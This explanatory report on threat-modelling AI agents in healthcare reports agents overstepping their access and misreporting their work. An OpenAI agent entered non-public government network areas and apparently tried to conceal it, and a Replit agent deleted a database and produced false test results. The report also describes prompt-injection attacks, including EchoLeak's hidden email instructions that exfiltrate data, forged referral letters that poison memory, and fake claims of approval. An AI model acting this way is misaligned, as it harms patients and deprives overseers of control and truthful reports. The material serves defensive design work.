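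*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work of this kind for assuming that the attacker can reach the memory store directly or has a user's login. The criticism is fair for an agent that only hospital staff can use, but it has less force at the clinic, where every patient has a portal login and the assistant reads whatever they write. The experimental evidence is weaker for the other route in the clinic example, where the assistant saves a forged letter to memory. An earlier attack through web pages worked only after the agent had stored the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

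### Agents that order tests and open records

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' actions, whereas the experiments on advice measure what a model writes. Agents in its simulated hospital could order tests, prescribe drugs and submit bills. An honest user gave the agent a routine task, while an outside attacker tampered with the material it read, its tool descriptions or its "skills" (reusable instruction files). The table gives the attacks' success rates for three models, each running in its developer's agent software. Each percentage for a single aim is based on roughly 25 to 30 attempts.

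| Attacker's aim | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe a needlessly expensive drug | 31.0% | 86.2% | 79.3% |
| Order a needless high-cost test | 0% | 84.6% | 34.6% |
| Order far too many tests | 0% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Raise the cost of the bill | 14.8% | 48.2% | 88.9% |
| Bill for a costlier category of care | 16.7% | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Change the diagnosis | 10.7% | 50.0% | 92.9% |
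| Ignore an allergy | 60.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Use identifying data without need | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 16.6% | 37.5% | 62.1% |

Attacks that raised costs worked well because each order was defensible on its own. In one run, a tampered tool description led a GPT-5.4 agent to order a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI for a patient with haemorrhoids. The agent still made the right diagnosis, so a reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have found nothing wrong. Under these attacks, the agents almost never ordered dozens of tests, which would have looked absurd.

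Allergies were a weak point even for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model. When a user told it, without any trickery, to prescribe a drug the patient was allergic to, it complied in 66.7% of cases. A hospital would do better to put the allergy check in the prescribing software than to rely on the model's judgement.

Chen and colleagues found that attacks by the user succeeded 43% to 75% of the time, depending on the agent. Newer models were more useful but only somewhat safer. GPT-5.4 completed 86% of routine tasks, up from 66% for GPT-5.2, while outside attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time, down from 47%.

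The clinic's assistant can't order tests, but it can open records, and a user may be able to persuade it to open more than it should. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 trials in which five models worked on synthetic patient records. Most of the tasks could be completed without names or other identifiers. The researchers varied the privacy policy in the agent's instructions and the pressure in the user's request. They put marker strings in the records to trace whether identifiers reached the final answer. They did not test instructions hidden in the records.

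Under the three strictest of four policies, DeepSeek V4 Pro fetched identifiers it didn't need in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials under the loosest policy, in about 0.5% under the next loosest and never under the two strictest. The most effective way to pressure the three weaker models was to claim, without support, that someone had already approved the access. This worked in 43% to 76% of trials under the stricter policies, compared with about 1% or less for a plain request.

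Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the three models' needless look-ups left no identifier in the final answer. The clinic's clerk, who sees only the draft reply, would miss these look-ups. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a check before each look-up almost eliminated the hidden ones. A fixed rule worked as well as a second model for this check, if the software knew which kinds of task needed identifiers. The clinic could apply such a rule to appointment requests, which rarely need more than one patient's details.

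### EchoLeak, an attack on a live product

In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's injection filter lets them through. The employee doesn't have to open the email. When the employee later asks Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and puts internal data in the web address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

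Most earlier email attacks needed the victim to click a link or open an attachment, so training staff to be careful gave some protection. Such training gives none against EchoLeak, because the victim only uses the assistant as intended. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected. EchoLeak was therefore not a breach, but it showed that this kind of attack worked in a widely used product with its safeguards switched on.

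There are few public tests of live health chatbots and prescribing services. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested commercial models, but in dialogues they created themselves and without the filters and checks a health company might add. A clinic that buys a finished product should ask the vendor for its test results or commission a test.

### Incidents without an attacker

In 2024, a transcription agent made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), a report on unauthorised agents, recounts the case. Nobody broke in, and the agent worked as designed. A threat model of the hospital's records system would not have caught the leak, because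 the agent gained access through the calendar invitation.

The second incident took place in Australia in mid-2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that Bettelheim cites, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending got into non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to conceal what it had done. The network held information on Medicare, the country's universal health programme. *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) and other trade coverage treated the incident as a reason to monitor agents more closely. It resembles Anthropic's cases of persistence, in which Claude worked around restrictions to finish a task. Bettelheim doesn't report that the agent reached any patient's medical record, so the incident is better evidence about how agents behave than about harm to patients.

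Both agents came from outside the organisation whose data they exposed, but staff bring in agents too. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, which sells digital security, 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. Imprivata has an interest in a high number, and "tools or agents" may include a doctor's use of an ordinary chatbot. Even so, the Ontario case shows how easily an agent can expose data. The clinic's team could ask staff which assistants they already use and add them to the data flow diagram.

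### What the laboratory rates leave out

These experiments measure how often an attack works once someone tries it, not how often anyone tries. Suppose the clinic's assistant handles 50,000 messages a year and an attack succeeds 37.5% of the time, the average for GPT-5.4 in the simulated hospital. The clinic can expect about two successful attacks a year if one message in 10,000 is hostile, but only about one every 53 years if one in a million is. Nobody has published the data the clinic would need to judge which rate is closer to its own. The lack of known injection breaches in hospitals is only mildly reassuring, because there is little to notice when an agent silently opens a record or copies a false memory.

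The choice of attacks also affects the rates. Chen and colleagues refined their attacks against a stand-in agent before the test, so their rates apply to a skilled attacker with time to prepare. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports much lower rates from a public competition, in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models running general-purpose agents. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The total includes every failed draft, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent also concealed the harmful action from its user, so the low rates don't show that hospital agents are safer than the simulation suggests. At 0.5% per attempt, a persistent attacker would need about 140 independent tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

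Some published attack success rates are wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored a set of recorded runs and found a success rate of 1.2% instead of the reported 21.7%. The original scoring had counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the use was harmless. One model's rate fell from 62.8% to zero because it had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and ignored it each time. Errors can also make a rate too low. Another fault discarded 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them but still counted them as trials. When a vendor quotes a rate, the clinic should ask what counted as success and whether the agent received the attack.

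These studies are least useful for predicting how today's models would do inside a finished product. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest commercial models in these medical experiments, did far better than the others at leaving identifiers alone, but that test contained no planted instructions, and both models already have successors. Results also differ so much between models of similar age, from 16.6% to 62.1% in the simulated hospital, that an average would help the clinic little in judging its own assistant. The studies are more useful as a list of attack routes to try: a letter that cites a consultant's decision, a patient who claims to have approval, a false entry in a nearly empty memory. The team can try each on a prototype with invented patients, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

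## How is the attack surface of an agent listed before the agent is built?

A team can list an agent's attack surface from a design document, before any code exists. The team needs to know where the agent gets its text, what the agent can do and whose permissions it uses. The eight steps below combine STRIDE with Microsoft's guidance for AI systems and with LINDDUN, a checklist of privacy threats. Nobody has tested all eight steps together, although researchers have tried several of them on healthcare systems. For the clinic message assistant, the steps produce a list of 15 threats. Limiting the assistant's EHR access to one patient at a time removes three of them and reduces three more.

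### Step 1: State the goal and the forbidden actions

The team writes one sentence about what the agent is for. At the clinic, the assistant answers routine messages about appointments and referrals, and books, moves or cancels an appointment when the patient concerned asks. The team then lists what the assistant must never do:

- show one patient's data to another person
- change an appointment for a patient who did not ask
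- send anything out of the clinic that a clerk has not approved
- answer questions about symptoms or treatment.

Each rule should be specific enough for a tester to tell when the assistant breaks it, so "handle bookings responsibly" is too vague. The clinic's design already breaks the third rule, because the appointment system emails a confirmation of every booking without a clerk seeing it first. Under the fourth rule, a message about chest pain could wait in the queue, and the consequences of that delay are a matter for clinical hazard analysis.

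Microsoft advises teams to begin with what they want to protect, and warns that they often under-protect abstract things such as trust and correctness. *Why Trust Your Agent?*, by Liam Kearns, gives the example of an agent that writes hospital reports from patients' records and chest X-rays. Kearns lists four assets: the records, the correctness of the report, the agent's hidden instructions and a library of reference X-rays. Correctness needs special attention because an altered report looks like a normal one and may affect care before anyone notices. The clinic's appointment book has the same weakness, since a wrongly cancelled appointment looks like any other free slot.

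### Step 2: List every source of text and who can write to it

The team next lists everything the model might read. It also records who can write to each source, because a trusted system can contain text written by a stranger.

| Source of text | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| The developers' instructions | The clinic's developers |
| Portal messages and photographs | Patients, relatives who use their logins, anyone who steals a login |
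| Referral letters | Other practices, anyone who can imitate one |
| EHR notes and scanned documents | Clinic staff, outside providers, patients who fill in forms |
| The assistant's memory | The assistant, and so anyone whose text it has read |
| The appointment book, including reasons for visits | Clerks, patients, the assistant |
| Tool descriptions and error messages | The suppliers of the EHR and the booking system |

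People outside the clinic and its suppliers can write to five of the seven sources. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, also treats clinical notes, scans and patient messages as untrusted text that may contain injected instructions.

A team listing an agent's attack surface needs to follow each text all the way to the model and name everyone who can change it along the way, because the name of a source can mislead. In Kearns's original application, the prompts contained data from a hospital database with proper access rules, but the data reached the model through the user's own browser, where any logged-in user could edit it with a common testing tool. Attacks by this route succeeded in 59 of 100 trials across five models. A team that wrote "patient database, clinicians only" in its table would have missed them.

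### Step 3: List what the agent can read, remember and do, and under whose account

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard inventory for this step, with fields for the agent's tools, memory, credentials, approvals and logs. A reviewer can use it to answer questions such as what the agent can do without a human and whether anyone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. Software companies already keep inventories of the code libraries in their products, but these don't show, for example, whether an agent can send an email without approval.

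The format's designers tried it on 13 open-source agents. It had the fields a reviewer would need to notice every applicable category of risk, while an ordinary software inventory had them for only 10.5% of the categories. The format's perfect score is weak evidence, because its designers chose the fields to cover such risks. The ordinary inventory's low score is more informative, and a clinic should not accept such an inventory from a supplier as a description of what an agent can do.

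The clinic's inventory might look like this:

- **Read:** all 20,000 patients' records, the appointment book and the memory.
- **Remember:** details from every patient's conversations, in one shared store with no expiry date.
- **Do:** draft replies, which a clerk approves; create, move or cancel any appointment, which nobody approves.
- **Account:** one machine account for the EHR and the appointment book.
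- **Evidence:** a log of each booking change, without the message that led to it.

"EHR access" is too broad an entry. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated EHR, uses FHIR, the standard that major EHR products use to exchange data. Its agents can look up laboratory results, medication, social history and clinical notes. They can also create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A supplier's ready-made connection might offer all of these when the clinic's assistant needs only a few, so the team should list each type of record separately and note whether the assistant can read or change it.

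The list of accounts should include credentials that the agent can reach but has no reason to use. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports on a group of healthcare agents in live use. One agent's start-up file contained 12 access keys, including keys for a code repository and a cloud AI service, and any program on the same machine could read them all.

### Step 4: Draw the data flow diagram and trust boundaries

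The team can now draw the diagram from its two lists. Each source of text becomes an arrow to the model, and each permission becomes an arrow to or from a data store or an outside party. At the clinic, thirteen flows connect the three external entities, two processes and three data stores. The confirmation email is the easiest flow to forget, because it goes straight from the appointment book to the patient.

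Trust boundaries go around the patients, the referring practices, the supplier's model, the clinic's record systems, and the assistant's code and memory. The memory needs a note because it is inside the assistant's boundary but holds text that came from outside.

### Step 5: Go through STRIDE

If the clinic's team goes through the elements one by one, using the usual categories for each type, it will have at least 66 questions to answer: 6 about external entities, 12 about processes, 9 about data stores and 39 about flows. At two minutes per question, this takes a little over two hours.

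For the memory, the team asks whether a letter could add a false note (tampering), whether one patient could see another's details (information disclosure) and whether someone could add so much junk that the assistant never finds the useful notes (denial of service). For the model, one spoofing question is whether it could treat a letter as an order from the clinic's manager.

For each arrow that carries text to the model, the team also asks what that text could make the agent do, given every tool it has. *ASTRIDE* (2025) puts attacks of this kind in a seventh category, "A" for agent-specific. Asking the question matters more than adding the category, and the team can draw further questions from ready-made threat lists. The team also asks how each tool could cause harm when used as permitted.

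### A published example, and its assumption about trust

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, applied STRIDE to a design for a health assistant. They adapted openCHA, an open-source framework for such assistants, and divided the system into five components:

- a web application, where patients and doctors type questions
- a healthcare platform, which holds patients' records
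- an orchestrator, which plans the steps and carries them out
- external resources, such as a translator and a medical knowledge base
- the LLM, with the software that updates and monitors it.

They drew eight trust boundaries: around the users, the healthcare platform, the external resources, the orchestrator, the LLM, the outside repository that supplies new model versions, the software that manages those versions, and the logs. They sorted the threats into three families. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic, target the infrastructure. Adversarial threats target the machine-learning model itself, for example by extracting a copy of it. Conversational threats, mainly prompt injection, work through the text the model reads. An attacker may combine them, for instance by breaking into the web application to reach the model.

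Prompt injection appears at two points on the diagram: the flow from the user to the web application, and the LLM itself. Developers can filter text at the first point and train the model to resist attacks at the second. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that security staff usually handle the filtering and data scientists handle the model, often working separately. A clinic's review meeting should therefore include both groups, or someone who can speak for the model's supplier.

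How a team draws the LLM in its diagram also affects which threats it finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi planned to run the LLM on their own servers, so they drew it as a process and considered all six STRIDE categories. If they had rented it, they would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly at spoofing and repudiation. The clinic rents its model but should not draw it as an external entity, because a hostile letter can still subvert the model, and the rules for external entities would leave out tampering and elevation of privilege.

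The paper demonstrates the method but doesn't show how complete the results are. It reports the threats for only 4 of the diagram's 49 elements, one of each type. It also assumes that the LLM's outputs are trustworthy, which leaves out the risk of hallucination (false statements that a model makes up).

A more serious weakness is that Nagaraja and Bahsi generally excluded components inside a boundary from direct analysis because they considered them trusted. In a later paper on the same system, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), they say they assumed that flows inside a boundary were secure. The assumption saves time, since a full pass over their diagram would involve at least 163 questions. But they did not apply it strictly. One of their four printed examples is a data store inside the orchestrator's boundary, and they found several threats to it.

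The assumption fails for agents because hostile text remains hostile after it crosses a boundary. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's design, the orchestrator fetches text from an outside knowledge base, stores it and later passes it to the planning software. Only the first flow crosses a boundary on the way in, but a hidden instruction in the text travels through all of them. In a similar case in Kearns's tests, the application's own X-ray library contained a note headed "SYSTEM UPDATE" that declared earlier results out of date, and four of the five models acted on it.

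Sharing inside a boundary can also expose data. Kearns's original application used one conversation with the model for everyone's requests, so an attack in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. Similarly, in *Caging the Agents*, every program on the machine could read the access keys without crossing any boundary.

The clinic's team should therefore analyse an internal flow as if it crossed a boundary when some of its text came from outside or when it draws on a store that holds several patients' data. The flow from the memory to the model meets both conditions.

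### Step 6: Add a privacy pass with LINDDUN

STRIDE covers unauthorised disclosure but not harms that arise when everyone uses the system as intended. LINDDUN, developed at KU Leuven, has seven categories of privacy threat.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about a person or group | Regular bookings and blood tests together suggest chemotherapy |
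| Identifying | Learning who someone is | A message without a name mentions a rare disease and a small village |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to prove that someone said or did something | The memory keeps a patient's question about alcohol treatment for years |
| Detecting | Working out from a system's behaviour that someone is involved | The reply "I can't discuss that patient" confirms that a neighbour attends the clinic |
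| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing more data than necessary | The assistant loads a full record to answer a question about parking |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information about the use of their data, or too little control over it | Patients don't know about the memory and cannot correct it |
| Non-compliance | Departing from laws, standards or good practice | The memory outlasts the clinic's limit for keeping messages |

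*Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* observes that most companies focus only on data disclosure and non-compliance. Going through all seven LINDDUN categories forces a team to consider the other five. Simple questions help with this. For the detecting category, MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* suggests asking whether a login page reveals that a user exists.

LINDDUN and STRIDE conflict over records. Under STRIDE, the clinic has a problem if it can't prove that a patient cancelled an appointment, but permanent proof that the patient asked about alcohol treatment is a problem for the patient under LINDDUN. The clinic could satisfy both by keeping a long-term log of booking changes and deleting the text of unrelated messages much sooner.

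NIST's *Question 2* shows how to apply LINDDUN to a laboratory that sequences genomes. The analysts examined each flow together with its source and destination, and decided which threat categories applied. Seven of the nine flows in the main example carried a linking threat. For example, sending samples to a laboratory known to be studying a certain disease could link the donors to that disease. The analysts also explained why they dismissed the other categories for that flow, so a later reviewer can check their reasoning. At the clinic, a confirmation email from "Infusion Unit Bookings" would create a similar link even if the message were blank.

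Generative AI adds relatively few new privacy threats. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended LINDDUN after finding 127 privacy threats in a chatbot for employees' questions. They then tested the extended version on a personal assistant made up of several agents, where only 9 of the 98 threats they found depended on the new material. The 9% is a rough figure, because the same researchers built and tested the framework and skipped parts of the assistant already covered in the chatbot. It still suggests that a clinic can start with the ordinary version of LINDDUN. Invented personal data, one of the additions, also belongs on the clinic's list. If the assistant wrongly tells a clerk that a patient has missed two appointments, there may be no stored record for the patient to correct.

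### Step 7: Write each threat as precondition, execution and impact

A note such as "prompt injection through letters" is too vague to act on. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) divide each threat into three parts: the precondition, which must already be true for the attack to work; the execution, which is what the attacker does; and the impact, which is the harm that follows. In their example, a system takes text from an outside source without cleaning it, an attacker hides an instruction there, and the LLM recommends a drug that could harm the patient. The format also works when there is no attacker and the execution is the agent's own mistake.

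In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) link the choice of protection to the three parts of a written threat: precondition, execution and impact. Some controls, such as stronger logins, make the precondition harder to meet. Others, such as filters for injected instructions, make the execution harder. Others limit the impact, for instance by narrowing the data within reach. Writing threats this way also shows which preconditions several threats share, so that one change can address all of them.

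The next table applies the format to the clinic's original design. The last column shows the effect of limiting EHR access to the patient in the conversation, with no other changes.

| No. | Threat | Precondition | Execution | Impact | After the EHR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden instructions in a referral letter (tampering) | The assistant can search every record while reading letters | The letter tells it to copy test results into a booking's reason field | Many patients' data leave by email | Shrinks to the referred patient |
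| 2 | Request for a neighbour's results (elevation of privilege) | The assistant can search every record for anyone who writes | A patient claims that the clinic has approved the request | The patient reads the results, if the clerk misses them | Gone |
| 3 | One patient's data in another's reply (information disclosure) | The assistant can search every record by name | It opens the record of someone with the same surname | A stranger reads the data, if the clerk misses it | Gone |
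| 4 | Planted text in another patient's record (tampering) | A search can return documents from every record | The assistant obeys an instruction in someone else's scanned letter | The patient gets a false reply or booking | Gone |
| 5 | Stolen portal login (spoofing) | The assistant can search every record for anyone who logs in | The thief asks about other patients | The thief collects many patients' data | Shrinks to the login's owner |
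| 6 | Stolen access key (spoofing) | The assistant's key opens every record | Another program on the server copies the key | An intruder downloads all 20,000 records | Shrinks if the EHR itself enforces the limit |
| 7 | Poisoned memory entry (tampering) | Patients share one memory, and letters can add to it | A false note gives a new address for a practice's test results | Results go to a stranger | Stays |
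| 8 | Old conversation in the wrong reply (information disclosure) | Patients share one memory | The assistant reuses details from a similar message | One patient learns another's private details | Stays |
| 9 | Mass cancellation of bookings (tampering) | The booking tool can change any appointment without approval | A forged letter announces that the clinic will close on Monday | Monday's patients miss their care | Stays |
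| 10 | Another patient's slot taken (no attacker) | The booking tool can change any appointment without approval | The diary is full, so the assistant moves someone else | A patient loses an appointment | Stays |
| 11 | Untraceable cancellation (repudiation) | The log omits the message behind each change | A patient denies having cancelled | The clinic cannot establish what happened | Stays |
| 12 | Flood of messages (denial of service) | The portal sets no limit on messages | Someone sends thousands of long ones | Urgent messages wait | Stays |
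| 13 | Attendance revealed (detecting) | The assistant responds differently to patients' names and strangers' names | Someone asks to move a colleague's appointment | They learn that the colleague is a patient | Stays |
| 14 | Illness inferred from bookings (linking) | The assistant sees a patient's bookings, tests and messages together | A son asks why his mother has so many appointments | The son learns about her cancer | Stays |
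| 15 | Diagnosis in a confirmation email (data disclosure) | The reason field accepts free text, and no clerk checks the email | The assistant gives the diagnosis as the reason | Relatives who share the inbox read it | Stays |

### Step 8: Change the design and record what remains

The first six threats all depend on the assistant's account being able to open every record. The clinic can remove that access by having the portal login identify the patient and the EHR issue a temporary key for that patient's record alone. For a referral letter, a clerk first matches the letter to a record, so the model doesn't choose whose record to open in either case.

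Threats 2 and 4 then disappear, because no search can return another patient's data. For the same reason, the assistant can no longer cause threat 3 by itself, but that threat could still arise if a clerk matched a letter to the wrong record. Threats 1 and 5 are limited to a single record. Threat 6 shrinks only if the EHR enforces the limit. If the orchestration code enforced it while holding the old key, anyone who stole that key could still open everything.

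Nine of the 15 threats stay, mostly because they involve the memory or the booking tool. That count understates the benefit, since the clinic no longer has a threat that could expose its whole patient list through the EHR. It does show that the team can't stop there. Several further changes are cheap at this stage:

- Give each patient a separate memory, which removes threat 8 and confines a false note to one patient.
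- Let the booking tool change only the current patient's appointments, which removes threat 10 and reduces threat 9 to one patient per letter.
- Replace the free-text reason with a short list of neutral phrases, which removes threat 15.
- Save the message behind every booking change and cap the number of messages per patient, which reduces threats 11 and 12.

Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature they cannot defend without unacceptable harm. The agent's memory may be such a feature. If nobody can name a task that needs it, leaving it out removes threats 7 and 8.

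Kearns's experiment supports this approach and shows its limits. The redesign divided the work among several agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and blocked any tool call not on a fixed list. It also assembled the prompts on the server, which closed the route through the user's browser. Attacks aimed at something other than the report, such as leaking data or misusing tools, fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. The redesign stopped seven attacks that had misused a tool before. In six of them, the model still attempted the forbidden call, and the list blocked it. Report accuracy also rose from 72.5% to 86.5%.

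Attacks that changed a patient's reported Covid-19 diagnosis still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 58.8%. They made up 32 of the 35 successful attacks on the new design. Kearns changed many things at once, ran each attack once per model and used mostly small models, so the exact rates won't apply to the clinic. The pattern probably will, because the agent must be able to write a diagnosis to do its job. Similarly, a forged letter could still cause the clinic's assistant to postpone the appointment of the patient named in the letter.

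Under Meta's Rule of Two, the new design still needs a person's approval when it handles letters, because in the same session it reads an outsider's text, has access to one patient's private data and can change a booking. The clinic could ask the clerk who matches each letter to a record to also approve the resulting booking.

Narrower access need not make the assistant less useful. In their trials of needless look-ups, Lee and colleagues found no clear overall difference in completeness between answers for which the agent had fetched patients' identifiers and answers for which it had not, although the graders often disagreed. But written restrictions can go too far. Under the second-strictest policy, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the look-ups its tasks required. After adding each restriction, the clinic should test that ordinary requests still work, including a parent's message about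 a child. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* also warns of extra development work, slower responses and the continuing cost of logs and approvals.

Teams will find less help with privacy threats. Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Right Tool for the Job* that researchers have catalogued many privacy threats and protections but have rarely connected the two. The clinic might find general guidance on linking, but not on a son who deduces his mother's illness from her bookings, so the team has to devise its own answer. For example, the assistant could discuss appointment times with relatives but refer any question about the reasons to the patient.

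For each threat that remains, the team records the response, the person responsible and the events that would prompt a review. Microsoft does not accept "low likelihood" as a response. For threat 1, the team might write that a hostile letter can still expose the record of the patient it names or change that patient's booking. The entry would add that the clerk approves bookings that come from letters, the practice manager accepts the remaining risk, and the team will review the threat if the assistant gains a new tool or the supplier changes the model. The team can then use a scoring method to decide which of the remaining threats to tackle first.

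## Which threat lists and frameworks exist for agents, and how do they differ?

The clinic's team found its 15 threats with two general checklists, STRIDE and LINDDUN, and some extra questions about text and tools. Several organisations have since published material specific to agents. They use the word "framework" both for lists of threats, such as memory poisoning, and for methods of finding threats in a system. OWASP's agentic guide and MITRE's ATLAS are lists. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is a method that includes a list. A team with only a list may tick off the entries without examining its own design closely, while a team with only a method depends on what its members already know about attacks on agents.

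### OWASP's 17 threats

Version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (December 2025) starts from a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent on which readers can locate each threat. In the single-agent diagram, an application takes in text, images, sound or video, passes them to one or more models, and calls tools and outside services. It also uses a long-term memory store and other data sources, such as a searchable collection of documents. The clinic message assistant closely matches this diagram. A second diagram adds messages between agents and, optionally, an agent that coordinates the others.

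OWASP numbers the threats T1 to T17 and groups them under six yes-or-no questions. If the answer to a question is no, the team can skip the threats in that group.

| Question | Threats to consider if yes | Clinic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T8 repudiation and untraceability | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations | Yes |
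| Does it act through tools or other systems? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 abuse of agent protocols, T17 supply chain compromise | Yes |
| Does it rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing | Yes, the portal login |
| Does it need people to do its work? | T10 overwhelmed human reviewers, T15 manipulation of users | Yes, the clerk |
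| Does it depend on several agents working together? | T12 poisoned messages between agents, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on groups of agents | No |

The clinic is left with 14 threats, two of which are missing from its own list. The first is T10, where an attacker overloads the people who check the assistant's work. The team had recorded a flood of messages as a cause of delay, but a flood also gives the clerk hundreds of extra drafts to check, and a hurried clerk may approve one that leaks data. OWASP describes a similar attack on an expense-claims system, where injected prompts generate thousands of minor approval requests until the reviewers approve a fraudulent one. The second is T17, where an attacker gets in through a supplier. The team knew that its suppliers write the tool descriptions the assistant reads, but had not recorded what would happen if an attacker got into a supplier's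 system and changed one.

The entries in OWASP's list overlap a good deal, so the number of threats a team has covered means little. OWASP mentions "agent hijacking", in which planted data makes an agent do something unintended, under both tool misuse and goal manipulation, and one of its scenarios for tool misuse is a poisoned memory. The list also deliberately leaves out general flaws in web applications and language models, which OWASP covers in other publications. A team that used only the 17 threats listed would therefore miss an ordinary SQL injection in the patient portal. The list also has no entry for a case in which a son works out his mother's illness from her bookings.

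The guide contains three example threat models, although its introduction refers to four: an office assistant with access to a user's email, files and calendar, an agent that watches home security cameras, and the expense-claims agent. None comes from healthcare, but the office assistant is similar to the clinic's case. In one example, hidden instructions make the office assistant search for sensitive data and send it out in a calendar invitation. This closely resembles the clinic's threat 1, in which a referral letter makes the assistant copy test results into the reason field of a booking.

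OWASP deliberately follows no single threat-modelling method and leaves each organisation to choose one that suits it. One reason is that methods can put off newcomers who are trying to understand the threats. Another is that MAESTRO, the method OWASP singles out for its treatment of agents, also covers traditional machine-learning and application threats, which are outside the guide's scope. This is reasonable for a reference work, but the team still has to work out where on its own diagram each threat could occur.

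### The Top 10 is a separate list

OWASP released a shorter list alongside version 1.1, and people often confuse the two. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, numbers its entries ASI01 to ASI10. In order, they are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

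OWASP synchronised the two lists, but their numbering differs. Memory poisoning is T1 in the guide and ASI06 in the Top 10. OWASP also has an older Top 10 for LLM applications, in which prompt injection is LLM01. If a supplier says its product "addresses the OWASP threats", the clinic needs to ask which list and version the supplier means.

The Top 10 is better for explaining the subject to a practice manager in ten minutes, and the guide is more useful in a design meeting because it has scenarios and protections for each threat. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the ten risks are not theoretical, and name an incident for six of them. This is somewhat overstated, because their example of goal hijack, EchoLeak, was a demonstration by researchers.

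The Top 10 announcement and the guide classify two of the other incidents differently. In one, an attacker added an instruction to the code of Amazon's Q programming assistant that told it to wipe the user's system. Amazon unknowingly published the update, which reached thousands of developers, but the instruction failed to run as intended. In the other, a programming agent from Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. The announcement classes the Amazon case as tool misuse and the Replit case as a rogue agent, while the guide puts both under supply chain compromise. Either label is defensible for the Amazon case, because supply chain compromise describes how the attacker got in and tool misuse describes what the agent was told to do. A team that writes each threat as precondition, execution and impact records both.

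### MAESTRO's layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, February 2025) set out MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) for the Cloud Security Alliance. A team using MAESTRO sorts the parts of its system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats.

| Layer | What it contains | At the clinic | One of Huang's threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core AI model | The rented LLM | A hidden trigger in the model |
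| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | The EHR and the appointment book | Tampering with stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | The orchestration code | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | The server that runs the assistant | An intruder moving from one system to the next |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | The log of booking changes | Sensitive data leaking through logs |
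| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | Access rules and retention limits | An attacker evading an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | The portal, the clerk and the referring practices | Tool misuse |

Huang's procedure has six steps. The team divides the system into layers, lists the threats to each one, looks for threats that cross layers, rates them all, plans protections, and then puts these in place and keeps monitoring. The search for threats that cross layers is the most distinctive step. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the server software (layer 4) to get into a running agent, plants false data in its store (layer 2), and so corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). The clinic doesn't train its own model, so an attacker there could not take the last step. But the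 clinic's threat 6 also crosses layers, because a program on the server copies the assistant's access key and the intruder uses it to download records from the EHR.

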